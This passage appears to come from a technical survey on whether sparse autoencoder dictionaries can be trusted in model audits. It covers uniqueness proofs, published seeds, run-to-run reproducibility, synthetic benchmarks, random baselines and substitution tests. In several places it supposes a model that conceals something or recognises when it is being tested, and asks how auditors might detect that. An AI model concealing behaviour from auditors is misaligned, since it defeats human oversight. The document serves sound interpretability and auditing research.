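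A luckier draw would not have helped, as counting the links shows. With k = 64, the theorem has to cover sets of 128 features, and γ must be below 0.5 even if β has its ideal value of 1. At d = 50, 128 features have 6,400 links to 512 dimensions, so at least 92% of the links collide. At d = 7, they have 896 links, and for any pattern, the collision rate averaged over all sets of 128 features is at least 52%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for Pythia-160M at d = 10.

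This argument applies to every dictionary in the table except those for Qwen and Llama with d = 7, because these have 2,048 dimensions and an average collision rate of about 19%. However, the theorem depends on the worst set. By a rough estimate, a random pattern of this size would contain more than 10¹⁵⁰ sets of 128 features that break the condition, so these dictionaries almost certainly fail too.

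The condition for orthogonal matching pursuit is even further from being met. At k = 64, it requires γ below 1/129. If d is 64 or less, at least two of the 4,096 Pythia-70M features must share a dimension, which makes γ at least 1/128, already too large. If d is 65 or more, any 65 features have at least 4,225 links to only 512 dimensions, so most links must land on a dimension that another link already uses, and γ is again too large.

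As with the earlier certificates, a failure does not prove that the codes are ambiguous. On the sets of 64 features that are actually active together, the median collision rate at d = 7 was 36%. But uniqueness concerns two such sets combined, and reconstruction error is a problem even with a perfect pattern. For an activation of length 1, two codes with the relative error of 0.541 from the table can have reconstructions 1.08 apart, or about 24 in the sum of absolute values. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the bound would then allow the codes to differ by a total weight of about 9, which is more than the total weight of 8 in a code of length 1 with 64 equal weights.

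### Confirming the draw from a published seed

The pattern can be regenerated from an 8-byte random seed. If a developer publishes the seed and the sampling code, an outsider can repeat the draw and check that every nonzero entry in the dictionary is in an allowed position. Training cannot undo the expansion, because the theorem covers any values on a given pattern. The outsider can also compute β from the finished dictionary. For sizes where the theorem applies, the remaining risk is an unlucky draw. The probability of an unlucky draw covers all sets of features at once, unlike the failure rate in a spot check.

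Repeating the draw does not show it was fair, because the developer could have tried many seeds and kept a convenient one. To rule this out, the developer could publish the code and the sizes, then take the seed from a later public lottery. The outsider would also need a numerical limit on the chance of an unlucky draw at the actual sizes, which the phrase "with high probability" does not give.

A fair draw is not evidence that the features describe the model. There is no obvious reason for a model's concepts to line up with seven randomly chosen dimensions. Mendoza-Smith found that more than 80% of the features at d = 7 shared less than 10% of their active tokens with any feature of an ordinary SAE, compared with 68% between two ordinary SAEs. A code can also be unique but wrong if it is built from wrong directions, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that SAEs can learn many wrong directions.

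The design also makes results harder to reproduce. When two dictionaries use different seeds at M = 512 and d = 7, a typical feature in one shares at most two or three of its seven dimensions with any feature in the other. If the values are equally large, its cosine similarity to the best match is at most 0.43, so the two runs cannot find the same directions.

### Adapting the model to its dictionary

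The alternative is to change the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a trained SAE after one layer and keep it fixed, so that later layers receive only its reconstructions. They then train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices, to bring the output probabilities back towards those of the original model. On Gemma models, 15 million tokens of training closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovered only partly:

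| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

Passing only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers removes the reconstruction error that weakened the earlier guarantees. The dictionary is therefore complete for everything those layers compute. But Chen and colleagues used ordinary SAEs, whose codes need not be unique.

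Miller and colleagues combined the same idea with their penalty on overlaps. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that activations in such a model have a unique and reliably recoverable representation, but the published measurements do not establish this. With 20 active features, the coherence certificate requires the largest overlap to be below 0.026, and Miller and colleagues do not report their largest overlap. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible value is about 0.020, and random directions would give about 0.13. Anyone with the dictionary could check whether it meets this requirement by computing all 2.1 billion overlaps, which takes seconds on a modern GPU.

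The penalty made interventions more precise. When Miller and colleagues swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another in school mathematics problems, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without it. The stable accuracy on such problems shows only that the penalty itself did little harm. It doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by inserting the dictionary, because the version without the penalty also ran through an SAE. The strictest penalty also left about a third fewer features in use.

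An adapted model may not work the same way as the original. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that an adapter's effect on activations depends on the input, so an auditor cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed correction. Chen and colleagues found that, with the same SAE, the adapted model's activations were slightly closer to the original's than the unadapted model's were. Average prediction loss also fell, but loss rose on 37% of tokens. A rare behaviour could change or disappear with little effect on that average.

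Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some applications. For an audit, whether the change is acceptable depends on which model people will use. If the developer deploys the adapted model with its dictionary in place, the auditor is examining the right system, but users get a model that performs worse than the original. If the developer deploys the original, the auditor also needs evidence that the two models share the behaviour in question, which a proof of unique codes in the adapted model does not provide.

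## Training the dictionary twice and comparing

A dictionary with unique codes can still be one of many that fit the same activations. Theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits, but they assume ideal data. In practice, researchers train a second dictionary from a different random start and compare the two to test the claim of reproducibility. The test requires activations and one more training run, which takes about four hours for the running example. Anyone can run it on an open model, but an auditor needs the developer's help to run it on a closed one.

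### How many activations would determine the dictionary

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that enough data determine a dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a dictionary has three independent features in three dimensions, with two active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of three planes, each containing two of the features. A rival dictionary with three features also has three planes, so among any four activations from one original plane, at least two must share a rival plane. If no two of the four lie on the same line through the origin, those two fix the plane, and the rival plane is the original one. The same argument covers the other two planes, so twelve activations are enough, four from each plane. Each feature lies on the line where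 two planes meet, so the rival dictionary has the same features.

With N features and k active at a time, a rival dictionary has C(N, k) possible supports, the number of ways to choose k features from N. If (k − 1)·C(N, k) + 1 activations share an original support, at least k of them must also share a rival support. Garfinkle and Hillar show that N original supports are enough. One can arrange the features in a circle and take every run of k neighbours. The total is

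N(k − 1)·C(N, k) + N.

For N = 3 and k = 2, this gives 12, as above. For the running example, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁰¹, while the SAE was trained on about 5 × 10⁸ activations.

This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave the necessary number as an open problem. The dictionary has 4,096 × 767 free numbers, and each activation adds 768 equations and 40 unknown weights. Counting equations therefore gives a rough minimum of 4,300 activations, below which there would be more unknowns than equations. The requirement could be anywhere between these two figures, so an auditor cannot use the theorem to determine whether 512 million activations are enough. The proof also needs about 10⁹⁸ activations with exactly the same 40 active features.

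The theorem also requires the dictionary's features to be linearly independent in certain sets. The simplest version requires this of every set of 2k features (a spark above 2k), which is NP-hard to check. A weaker version requires it only of the features in any two of the chosen supports, taken together. For the circular arrangement, a computer could check all of these sets in a few hours, since there are about 8.4 million of them, with at most 80 features each. But this check settles only the case without reconstruction error. With error, the theorem limits how far a rival dictionary's features can be from the originals, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the constant in that limit.

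A newer theorem, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), also covers alternative dictionaries of other sizes. It assumes the lower half of the RIP and data that vary fully within every combination of k features. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2k features at once for some activations. Real SAEs do not describe activations exactly, so this theorem does not apply to them directly either.

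### Matching the features of two runs

Researchers train SAEs with different random seeds and match their features, as in the earlier comparison of four SAE designs. Two SAEs list their features in different orders, so researchers usually look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. They report the average similarity of the pairs and often also the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

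*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three such measures. The first is the average similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary. The second is the share of features whose similarity to that counterpart is above 0.7. The third, and strictest, counts a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both match it to the same counterpart, with both similarities above 0.7.

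The usual threshold, a similarity of 0.7, is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because it allows an angle of about 45.6 degrees between them. The first section described two perpendicular features and the same pair turned by 45 degrees. These two dictionaries give different codes for almost every activation, but they match completely under the usual threshold because, ignoring signs, each feature in one has a similarity of 0.707 with a feature in the other. A similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the nearest of 4,096 random directions to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.13.

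### Opposite conclusions about the same small model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) concludes that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a universal list of the model's features. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), published a few months later, argues that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it routinely. Both groups trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The largest comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), covers 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, an older small model.

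| Study | Activations | Features | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward block | 32,768 | Shared, strict | 42% |
| | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward block | 131,000 | Shared, strict | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | Average similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Nearest above 0.7 | about 75% |

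The different measures explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If 42% of pairs matched almost perfectly, the remaining 58% would need an average similarity of nearly 0.7 to bring the overall average to 0.80. Paulo and Belrose instead found two distinct groups, one with high similarity and one with low.

Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and their Pythia dictionary was twice as large. Agreement falls as k increases, too. Longer training raises agreement, but Paulo and Belrose got lower agreement with 8 billion training tokens than Song and colleagues did with 500 million, so training length doesn't explain the difference. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement. Their 0.80 is therefore what tuning can achieve, and a dictionary that an auditor downloads may have lower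 agreement.

The two groups also disagree about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found that the older design, which penalises the sum of the weights, is more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. With about 60 active features, 81% of the older design's features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the older design reconstructed only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. One likely reason for the conflict is that the older design left more features almost unused in Song and colleagues' experiments, and an average over all features includes them.

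A convincing label does not show that a feature is reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label predicted the feature's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the similarity between the feature and its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10.

### Similar scores with different features

An auditor can't rely on benchmark scores in place of a second run, because two dictionaries can have similar scores but different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million, reconstruction and several other scores were often close to the reference, but the features still differed. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features met the strict standard for a shared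 feature at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million.

The two dictionaries appear to agree much more under a looser measure. At 5 million activations, matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave the same partner for 67% of features, but most of those features pointed in clearly different directions from their partners. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responded to medical terms and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

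Even these figures may overstate reproducibility. In two of the three pairs the study describes in detail, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. If the initial weights were independent, the chance of this for a given pair would be less than one in 10,000, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

The study also proves that features should agree as the data grow without limit, but the proof assumes that all optimal SAEs have the same features, which is most of what an auditor would want it to establish.

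### Why training can end with different features

The loss alone does not determine a unique dictionary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse very sparse data, in which activations almost never contain more than one true feature. An approximation to the loss is then zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each true feature's direction correctly, whichever learned features it uses to do so. If there are more learned features than true ones, many solutions meet this condition, and Tang and colleagues show one with near-zero loss in which no learned feature matches a true one. Training can also stop at a suboptimal solution, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to the large number of such solutions.

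The model's activations may also have no exact dictionary to find. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study a network that learns to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of its optimal representation that affects the labels is a linear function of the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear. A sum of fixed directions could then only approximate it, and training the dictionary twice might produce different approximations.

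Even with enough dimensions, recovering the individual variables requires further conditions. Zhou and Klindt prove that recovery is possible if the variables are sparse and the spark of the true mixing matrix is above 2k. In their simulations, a sparse decoder trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested, so the necessary information was present. Dictionary learning, trained without them, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active and did worse when more were active.

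On real activations, much of the disagreement between runs may come from choosing different axes within the same space, as with the two pairs of perpendicular features. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs, and about 10% of the features in their main experiment were unstable. These features span fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and they span nearly the same space from one run to another. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that different choices of axes may not explain every unstable feature. More training doesn't eliminate unstable features, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens.

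### What agreement and disagreement show

If the data determined a single dictionary and training always found it, two runs would return the same features. When the features differ, at least one of the two dictionaries is not that single dictionary. The comparison does not show which one, and both may still contain many correct features.

Two runs may differ because the dictionary is too small, for example. If a model has 100,000 features and each SAE has room for 4,096, the runs could keep different features. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a small dictionary should recover the most common features first. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and similar tasks. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072. This suggests that many features do not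 depend on dictionary size, although we can conclude less about the remaining 30%.

Two runs can also disagree because the dictionary is too large, even when both have found nearly all the true features. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 learned ones, Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs. The first average covers the best match for each of the 80 true features, while the second covers all 160 learned ones, including the surplus features, which can differ between runs.

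If training reliably finds a unique dictionary, two runs must agree. But they can also agree because they make the same mistake, since they share their data, architecture and training objective. Feature absorption is a likely example, because the sparsity limit rewards it in every run. Both dictionaries could contain the same "starts with S" feature with the same gap, and the match would count as a success.

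Runs can also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same one. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped. Tang and colleagues propose deliberately tying some features during training to directions chosen in advance. This improved recovery in their tests, but if two runs use the same chosen directions, their agreement on those directions is not evidence that the directions are right.

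Varying more than the seed makes the test stronger. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different sources of text, between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of sources. Shared training data cannot explain those matches, though the architecture and objective were the same.

The number of runs matters when the audit depends on one particular feature. Comparing two dictionaries gives a good estimate of the average reappearance rate over thousands of features, but a poor estimate for any single feature. A feature that reappears in all of five further runs could still have a reappearance rate of only 55%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is above 95%, the feature must reappear in all of 59 further runs, which would take about ten days of computing for the running example.

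### Different dictionaries that are equally usable

Researchers who see an SAE as a practical tool can reply that it need not be unique. This is a good answer for some audits, where the dictionary is only needed to find something worth testing and the evidence comes from the later test. If a feature leads an auditor to suspect that a model recognises when it is being tested, the auditor can check this with experiments on the model, whether or not another dictionary would have provided the same lead. If a feature serves as an alarm for harmful requests, the developer can measure its error rate on new examples.

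Differences between dictionaries are also harmless when the conclusion does not depend on the choice of axes. If two runs find the same plane but split it along different axes, the amount of an activation that lies in the plane is the same for both. An auditor could therefore monitor the whole plane, provided that the labels describe it as a whole.

The reply fails when the conclusion is that something is absent, because another equally good dictionary may have the feature this one lacks. Training more dictionaries and searching all of them helps, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

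The missing features may have little effect on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features barely changed reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But they averaged over ordinary text, where a feature that matters only in rare cases has almost no effect on the result. Rare features are also the least reproducible. In the TopK SAE of Song and colleagues, the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens. If a model rarely conceals anything, a feature for concealment would probably be closer to the rarest group.

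## Synthetic data with known features, and random baselines

Two dictionaries that agree can share mistakes, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Researchers can instead generate artificial activations from features they chose and count how many a dictionary recovers. They can also fix part of a dictionary at random values and see whether its quality scores drop. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

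### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, whose feature frequencies are closer to those in trained dictionaries, the most common features are active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

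They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. TopK is the standard design from the earlier sections. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each one, from the smallest to the full set, has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

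When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

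A dictionary can reconstruct activations well but recover the true features poorly, partly because common features account for more of the variance. In the unequal version, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary that finds only these can reconstruct a large part of most activations.

The rest can come from approximation. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with any given vector and so captures 12% of its squared length. The next direction captures a similar share of what remains. By a rough estimate, a good solver that picks 20 of these directions could capture more than three quarters of the squared length of almost any vector, even one with no sparse structure. A dictionary with none of the true features could therefore explain 71% of the variance.

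### Whether the artificial data are realistic

Real activations may be easier to decode than this synthetic data in one respect, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are very crowded. Korznikov and colleagues consider the test easy because its features are independent of each other, and they argue that realistic data would only be harder. But a feature's closest neighbour typically overlaps with it by about 0.36. If an encoder simply measured how far an activation points along each true direction, about 40 inactive features would score as high as a typical active one, when only about 20 features are active. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions can still be learned despite this crowding.

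Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The closest neighbours overlap by about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies, so "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, since real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the set of features in the model.

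No architecture recovered the features perfectly here either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each learned feature as a detector of its closest true feature, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. SAEs that choose features one at a time by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor features. When the directions were more crowded, their reconstruction improved and their features got worse.

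An architecture's name is a poor guide to how many features it will recover, so TopK's large lead over the other three designs in the first test is not enough reason for auditors to prefer it. Korznikov and colleagues consider that lead an artefact of the simplified data, because on real activations TopK did no better against their random baselines than the other designs. When they ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, ranked Matryoshka first, but they measured recovery differently and had changed the Matryoshka training loss to keep more features in use.

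Tests with planted features come closest to checking whether a dictionary is right, but they test the training method, not the dictionary an auditor has downloaded. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run them, since training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. Even a method that passes could still fail on structure that nobody thought to simulate, such as the curved concepts described earlier.

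### Dictionaries with random parts

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and three deliberately weakened versions of each.

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
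- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes the contexts that activate each feature. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

| Score | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
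| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also report interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. They summarise the baselines as matching trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baseline's probing score comes from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

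The interpretability score measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes the description. A second copy then uses it to sort 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, so guessing scores 0.5. The test does not use the feature's direction. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to activate a feature on a coherent group of passages. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The test is fairly easy because the non-activating passages are random and seldom resemble the activating ones.

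Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language. The tester finds the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then measures how well that feature predicts the label on new texts. With 73,728 features, at least one is likely to be somewhat related to the concept, even if the features are random. On the same layer, Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 without a dictionary by probing selected coordinates of the activation directly. The trained SAE scored 0.07 higher than that, and the frozen decoder 0.04 higher. The trained SAE has a clearer lead when the tester can use five features.

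Causal editing tests whether the model uses a feature. The tester copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still expecting its people to speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well everything else stays the same. A search over thousands of examples selects which features to copy, so a good selection can compensate for poor features.

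An edit that changes nothing has no side effects, so it should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every version, including the trained SAE, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the trained SAE there mainly because none of the versions can edit much. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is also close to the 0.5 expected from an edit that changes nothing.

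The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training chooses perpendicular to that starting point. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting point. This rules out a close match, but an overlap of 0.6 may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68. The score for probing with one feature fell to 0.64, slightly below the score for selected coordinates of the activation.

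These baselines therefore test the scores more than the dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. This is still a serious problem for an auditor, because a dictionary can get good scores even when its directions have stayed within 37 degrees of random ones. Running the comparison requires activations and about 12 hours on an A100 GPU for each baseline.

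### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A random network has learned nothing about language, so features found in it cannot reflect learned computation.

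A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged which highlighted tokens fitted each label. In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, especially the largest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The labels then predicted the features' activity little better than chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to every SAE.

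The scores given to feature labels may mostly measure structure in the text. Even in a random network, every "the" starts with the same vector. If the inputs are sparse combinations of dictionary vectors, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z with a different dictionary, WD. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments random networks preserved sparse structure and sometimes increased it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a random network could therefore find a feature for a single word, and a label such as "the word 'the'" would be correct.

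Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with a simple additional measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that a good average interpretability score does not establish that SAEs have found learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

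### What SAEBench can separate

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, is the standard benchmark for SAEs. It has eight tests. Four cover reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A fifth measures feature absorption, and a sixth checks whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge without damaging other knowledge. The last two delete small groups of features and check whether this removes one concept and leaves others intact. Running all eight on a dictionary with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B takes nearly two hours on a consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup.

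The benchmark can distinguish between some architectures. Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and on removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier, although their reconstruction was slightly worse. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their baselines on either test, so nobody knows how well a partly random dictionary would do on them.

Smaller differences are hard to detect. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that random variation in several scores hides small improvements unless researchers train many copies, which is often too expensive. The results also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage in removing unwanted correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly.

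A high score is also weak evidence about features outside the benchmark. Sparse probing uses 35 classification tasks from five public datasets, on subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each dictionary. An auditor looking for a concealment feature would need labelled examples of concealment, which are much harder to get than labelled product reviews.

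### Designing an informative spot check

An auditor can make a spot check more informative by first running it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-imaging methods showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends comparing each finding with the same method's output on a randomised network. Which parts to randomise depends on the claim. An auditor can use a fully random model to test whether training matters, or reset only some layers to test whether those layers matter. Testing whether the learned directions matter requires a dictionary whose directions are frozen rather than learned.

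An auditor who searches 73,728 features for the best match to "concealment" should run the same search on the random dictionary. If each feature had a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 3,700 would pass. Retesting the best match on new examples rules out matches that were accidents of the sample, but a random direction can still have a real correlation with a concept. Testing a single feature also takes more data than usual, because with 100 test passages, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.03, as large as the gap between the trained SAEs and the baselines.

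A random baseline is easy to beat. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes 15 dictionaries for a model that analyses astronomical data. In a causal test, all 15 did better than a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a method that needs only one subtraction. An auditor should therefore also compare the dictionary with the simplest method that could do the same job.

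The check should also include known features that a good dictionary ought to find. A developer could add known directions to a small share of real activations before training the dictionary, and the auditor could count how many it recovers. Some of the planted features should be very rare, because SAEs miss those. The auditor should score directions and supports separately, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* does, to tell a bad dictionary from a weak encoder. If the dictionary is already trained, the auditor can instead check whether any feature detects a concept that a supervised classifier reliably detects in the activations. Planting a behaviour in the whole model tests the entire audit, which is a harder problem.

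From these comparisons, the auditor can report the rate of false alarms on the random version and the rate of misses on the planted features. If the dictionary recovers all of 60 planted features, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence, for features of that kind and frequency. The auditor should report results for common and rare features separately, because a good average could hide a complete failure on the rare ones.

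Someone other than the dictionary's maker should choose the features and the test texts, after the maker hands over the final dictionary and its labels. Otherwise the maker can tune the dictionary to the test, which is easy with a public benchmark. The auditor should also fix the pass mark in advance. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, did this by storing a timestamped fingerprint of the scoring code, including the predictions and thresholds, before training the networks for the final test. The maker should commit to a random seed in the same way, because in the astronomy study changing only the seed moved the results by up to 18.4 percentage points.

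## Running the model through its dictionary, and proofs about behaviour

Benchmarks built on labelled concepts examine only a small part of a dictionary. A substitution test checks more directly whether the dictionary leaves anything out. Researchers replace an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how much the predictions get worse. The test does not require unique codes, because the later layers receive only the reconstructed activation, whichever features went into it.

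### The substitution test

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which runs the same text through the model three times: with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero. The result is

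loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original).

Suppose the three losses are 3.0 for the original, 3.4 for the reconstruction and 11.0 for zeros. The share of loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 0.95, even though a rise of 0.4 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token only e^(−0.4), or 67%, of its former probability. The score is high mainly because setting an activation to zero raises the loss so much, which makes the denominator large. The rise from the original to the reconstruction is more informative, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports it directly as the "splice cost".

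Both numbers are averages over ordinary text. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a passage where the model is concealing something, and the reconstruction does as much damage there as replacing the activations with zeros would, raising the loss by 8. The average loss then rises by 0.00008 and the score falls by 0.00001, too little for anyone to notice. An auditor could look at the loss on each token instead of the average, but would still need test passages where the model conceals something.

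A high score is also easier to reach when the code is less sparse. In one comparison from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE trained on 5 million activations recovered 0.972 of the loss, and one trained on 50 million recovered 0.977. Both had more than 1,800 features active on an average token, too many for a person to read.

The test takes little compute. For Pythia-160M, three passes over a million tokens take about 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern GPU can do in less than a minute. Anyone can run the test on an open model, but the developer of a closed model has to run it or provide access.

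### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers call the unexplained part of an activation "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 150,000 of about 247,000 activations to fit a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error, and tested the map on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and would have predicted none if the errors were random noise. A similar map predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

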